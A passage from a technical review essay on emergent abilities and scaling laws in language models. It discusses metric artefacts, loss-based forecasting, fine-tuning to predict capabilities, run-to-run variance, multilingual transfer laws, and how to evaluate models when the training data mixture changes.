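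Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence between steps is unrealistic. A smooth metric also doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two broad exams, MMLU and C-Eval, stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer provably can't solve without enough layers. This shows that real thresholds exist, but not that they caused the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

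Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six of the emergent tasks improved in models whose scores were still near chance. They pointed out that this improvement didn't predict the model size at which scores would rise. Researchers also can't choose a metric just because it changes smoothly with size, since users often need the whole answer to be right. For example, a program with one wrong line may be useless.

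### Whether cross-task effects depend on the metric

Both and colleagues defend their use of accuracy by analogy with phase transitions, in which only some quantities change abruptly. When ice melts, its rigidity disappears suddenly, but its temperature doesn't jump. A smooth curve for one measure therefore doesn't rule out a real transition in another.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a smooth metric as proof that nothing sudden happened. But it can't show that a transition is real, because a researcher could always pick a metric that changes abruptly. Evidence from inside the network is more useful. In Both and colleagues' joint models, for example, orderly embeddings appeared before accuracy on addition rose.

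*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies a similar approach to changes during training. Several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed sharply in the same short period, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if they are all computed from the same generated text.

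The metric problem is less serious for cross-task effects than for jumps with model size. Measuring a cross-task effect involves comparing two training conditions on the same metric, so if joint training left accuracy per step (p) unchanged, it would leave accuracy over L steps (p^L) unchanged too. The metric can still exaggerate a real difference. For example, raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95 raises ten-step accuracy from 0.35 to 0.60.

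Kim and colleagues measured the shorter plateaus in the loss, so their finding doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing score. The scoring is also unlikely to explain the result of Park's crossing task. Its answers are true or false, so there is no chain of steps in which errors could build up, and the single-task model lacked a readable map as well as the right answers. In the span-head experiments, the metric changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Joint training made the head about four times as likely to find every number in a sum, but its recall, which gives partial credit, rose only 2.8-fold.

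The reductions in model size that Both and colleagues report are harder to judge. Their models get credit only for the final answer, so the reductions might be larger or smaller under a metric that gives partial credit. The benefit doesn't seem to be an artefact of the metric, since the training loss also fell faster with joint training.

### Forecasting from the pretraining loss

Many researchers first predict a model's pretraining loss and then predict a skill from the loss, rather than predicting the skill directly from model size. This works because models of different sizes tend to perform about equally well on a task if they have reached the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence and cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the relationship holds across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, provided the pretraining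 data stays the same.

That condition fails when developers change the training mixture. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give an example in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* with two training sets, C4 and RedPajama, which are collections of web text and other documents. Losses on different training sets aren't comparable, so researchers have to measure every model's loss on a common validation set. RedPajama looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when the validation set was C4, but C4 looked better when the validation set was a collection of computer code.

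A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, so at equal code loss it does better on conversation. Neither validation set is wrong, but no single number can measure overall ability across models trained on different data mixtures.

Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models trained at different scales. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth curve that researchers could extrapolate. On the other tasks, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to predict. The 39% comes from one set of models, so it isn't a general success rate. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for those models.

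Small changes in the test mattered too. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell as scale increased in one study but improved smoothly in another that differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to confirm a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it.

### Fine-tuning a small model to find what is coming

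Extrapolation is hardest when every existing model performs at chance, because there is no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning models on the task can provide an early signal. The ability appears in weaker models than it does with ordinary prompting, and in still weaker ones with more fine-tuning data.

They model performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold, and as a straight line after that:

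performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the threshold loss. Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 3,000 examples, 2.0 with 300 and 1.9 with 30. Extending this pattern to the five examples in an ordinary prompt gives a threshold of about 1.82. Larger models should therefore show the ability without fine-tuning once their loss falls below 1.82.

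Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. Loss is measured in nats, and lowering it by 0.1 means giving the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. They then left out the better checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

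| Test | How much more compute the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats corresponds to roughly a two- to threefold difference in model size. This estimate is based on a separate forecast for a hard programming test, in which Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 would need its loss to fall by another 0.15 nats, and converted this to an increase from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. Most of the errors in the main experiments were smaller than 0.1 nats. Checking the programming forecast would require training a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data.

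The experiments also give direct evidence that thresholds depend on the training data. Two series of OpenLLaMA models differed only in the text they were trained on. The second series started to do well on MMLU and CommonsenseQA in weaker models, as measured by loss on a common validation set. For MMLU, fine-tuning the small models correctly predicted which series would succeed first, so this method can help compare data mixtures before anyone trains a large model on them.

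However, predicting abilities by fine-tuning works only for those that someone has thought to test. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or helps the model learn it faster.

### When identical runs end differently

A forecast can also fail because two runs with the same data and model size can end differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups according to whether they had learned to handle longer numbers.

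As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the most common outcome and may mistake the jump for a sharp threshold. The runs still split into successes and failures under a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the split.

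Zhao, Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the training mixture. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output head with random weights, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They ran 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some scored near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around or above the guessing level. A version three times as large consistently did so with only 10%.

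Most of this difference reflects learning to answer with one of the four letters, not learning the subjects. Learning this format may also explain part of the jump on MMLU in ordinary pretraining. Reinitialising the top of one trained model takes less compute than training 80 models from scratch, but full runs might vary more or less. Still, the experiment shows that changing the mixture can change the *probability* of learning a skill, which you can't measure with a single run per mixture.

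If a skill appears in 30% of runs at some model size, an experimenter who trains one model has a 70% chance of missing it. Training three models reduces that chance only to 34%. None of Michaud and colleagues' 40 single-task networks learned their composite task, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

### Scaling laws with terms for transfer

Another approach is to put the mixture into the scaling law. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, did this for languages, using 774 training runs with models of 10 million to eight billion parameters. They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

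D_eff = D_target + Σᵢ τᵢDᵢ + τ_other · D_other

Each weight τ measures how much a token in another language contributes relative to a token in the target language. Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Swahili, 20 billion of English with a weight of 0.3, and 50 billion of other languages with a weight of 0.05. For Swahili, this counts as 10 + 6 + 2.5 = 18.5 billion tokens. The full formula also discounts text that the model has already seen.

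Longpre and colleagues tested several laws on runs left out of the fit. The table shows R², where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value means the law predicted worse than always using the average.

| Scaling law | Largest models | Unseen mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| Earlier multilingual law | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, all other languages pooled | 0.89 | 0.66 |
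| ATLAS, separate weights for three languages | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Including the total amount of other text in the law was enough to predict the largest models' loss well, but it barely improved predictions for new mixtures. For those, the law had to account for which languages the other text was in, and even then it left 18% of the variation in loss unexplained. It also can't predict the effect of adding an entirely new language, because estimating a language's weight requires training runs that include that language.

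A second formula estimates how many more parameters and how much more text a model needs as languages are added. To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them, a developer needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Transfer between languages reduces the text needed per language by 32%, but the compute still rises 3.8-fold.

These laws predict loss, and a smooth loss curve may not show when a model acquires a particular skill. They also describe languages, which have much more in common with each other than addition and finding a maximum do. Longpre and colleagues cite similar laws for mixtures of other kinds of text.

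### From pairs of tasks to larger mixtures

Testing every possible mixture is impossible, so it would be useful if tests on pairs were enough. Longpre and colleagues measured how much each language helps another by comparing a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language with a model trained on equal parts of two. If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss. If the bilingual model needs only 70 billion, the score is (84 − 70) / 42, or 0.33, while a negative score means the second language interferes with the first.

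Longpre and colleagues found that languages with the same script or from the same family interfered less, and that script mattered more than family. But a language that helps another doesn't necessarily benefit in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11, so each direction needs its own measurement. The published matrix covers 1,444 pairs, but they measured only 80 directly and estimated the rest from other training signals, with an R² of 0.85.

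ATLAS succeeded on unseen mixtures, but its pairwise scores were only starting values for weights that the researchers then fitted to whole mixtures. Its success therefore doesn't show that pairwise scores are enough to predict how a mixture will behave. The mixture of multiplication, MAX and addition is a clear counterexample. It was harmful, but tests on pairs would have suggested that it helps, because addition on its own made little difference to multiplication. Park's best-teacher rule, which predicts the effect of a pair from the better of its two tasks, failed in a similar way for pairs that included distance.

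Similarity between representations is even less well tested as a predictor. In Park's experiments, it was only weakly related to transfer between tasks, and one unusual task may explain part of that. Both and colleagues propose a more specific measure, a separation score for how clearly a model's embeddings group numbers by their remainders. Tasks that produced higher scores tended to help harder tasks more. But grouping by remainders can't be the whole explanation, because MAX helps with multiplication at prime moduli, where there are no useful divisors to group by. Both and colleagues describe their account as a partial theory, and they haven't used it to predict the results of new mixtures.

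### General ability and particular skills

Some researchers think the difficulties with individual tasks matter less than they seem to, because scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. Snell and colleagues cite observational scaling laws, which use these correlations across many model families to make forecasts. They also note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a task from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Those smaller models could already do the task to some extent.

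Other researchers emphasise skills that such forecasts miss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but others remain and appear as splits between random seeds and as reorganisations inside the network.

Both views can be right. If 100 skills each appear suddenly, at model sizes spread evenly over a wide range, the average score rises steadily and is easy to extrapolate, but it doesn't show which skill will appear next. A forecast of the average may be good enough for a company planning its products, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether the next model can carry out a particular cyberattack.

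The correlations between benchmarks may also depend on developers using similar training data. Reinforcement learning on only the Countdown number game more than halved one model's coding score. A model trained on an unusual mixture could therefore be much better or worse at a particular skill than we would predict from its general ability.

### What to test when the mixture changes

When the training mixture changes, an evaluator shouldn't assume that an old threshold or an old relationship between loss and skill still holds. The check that takes the least compute is to train small models on the old and new mixtures, with several seeds per mixture, and compare the skill at equal loss. The comparison should measure loss on more than one validation set, including text close to the skill. If the small models all perform at chance, fine-tuning them with different amounts of data can show whether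 the new mixture has brought them closer to acquiring the skill.

To find which part of the mixture is responsible, evaluators do better to remove one component at a time from the full mixture than to test components in pairs. With ten components, this takes ten comparisons instead of 45, and it measures each component's effect in the presence of the others. If two components can replace each other, removing either one alone may have no effect, so the evaluator should also remove closely related components together. These runs need to be matched for compute or examples, just as a single-task control does.

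The tests should record partial credit as well as complete success, and they need enough questions to detect rare successes. A model that solves 0.6% of problems needs about 500 questions to have a 95% chance of solving at least one. Evaluators should also check whether a low score reflects the answer format, since a little fine-tuning can produce a high score on a task the model seemed unable to do.

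Finally, the tests should cover skills that the new data wasn't meant to affect. A developer who adds mathematics data will naturally test mathematics, but cross-task effects can appear in coding, in another language or in how the model responds to harmful requests. The evaluator can use small models to help choose which of these to examine first. However, some skills may appear only in the full-sized model, so the evaluator has to repeat the broad tests on it before release.
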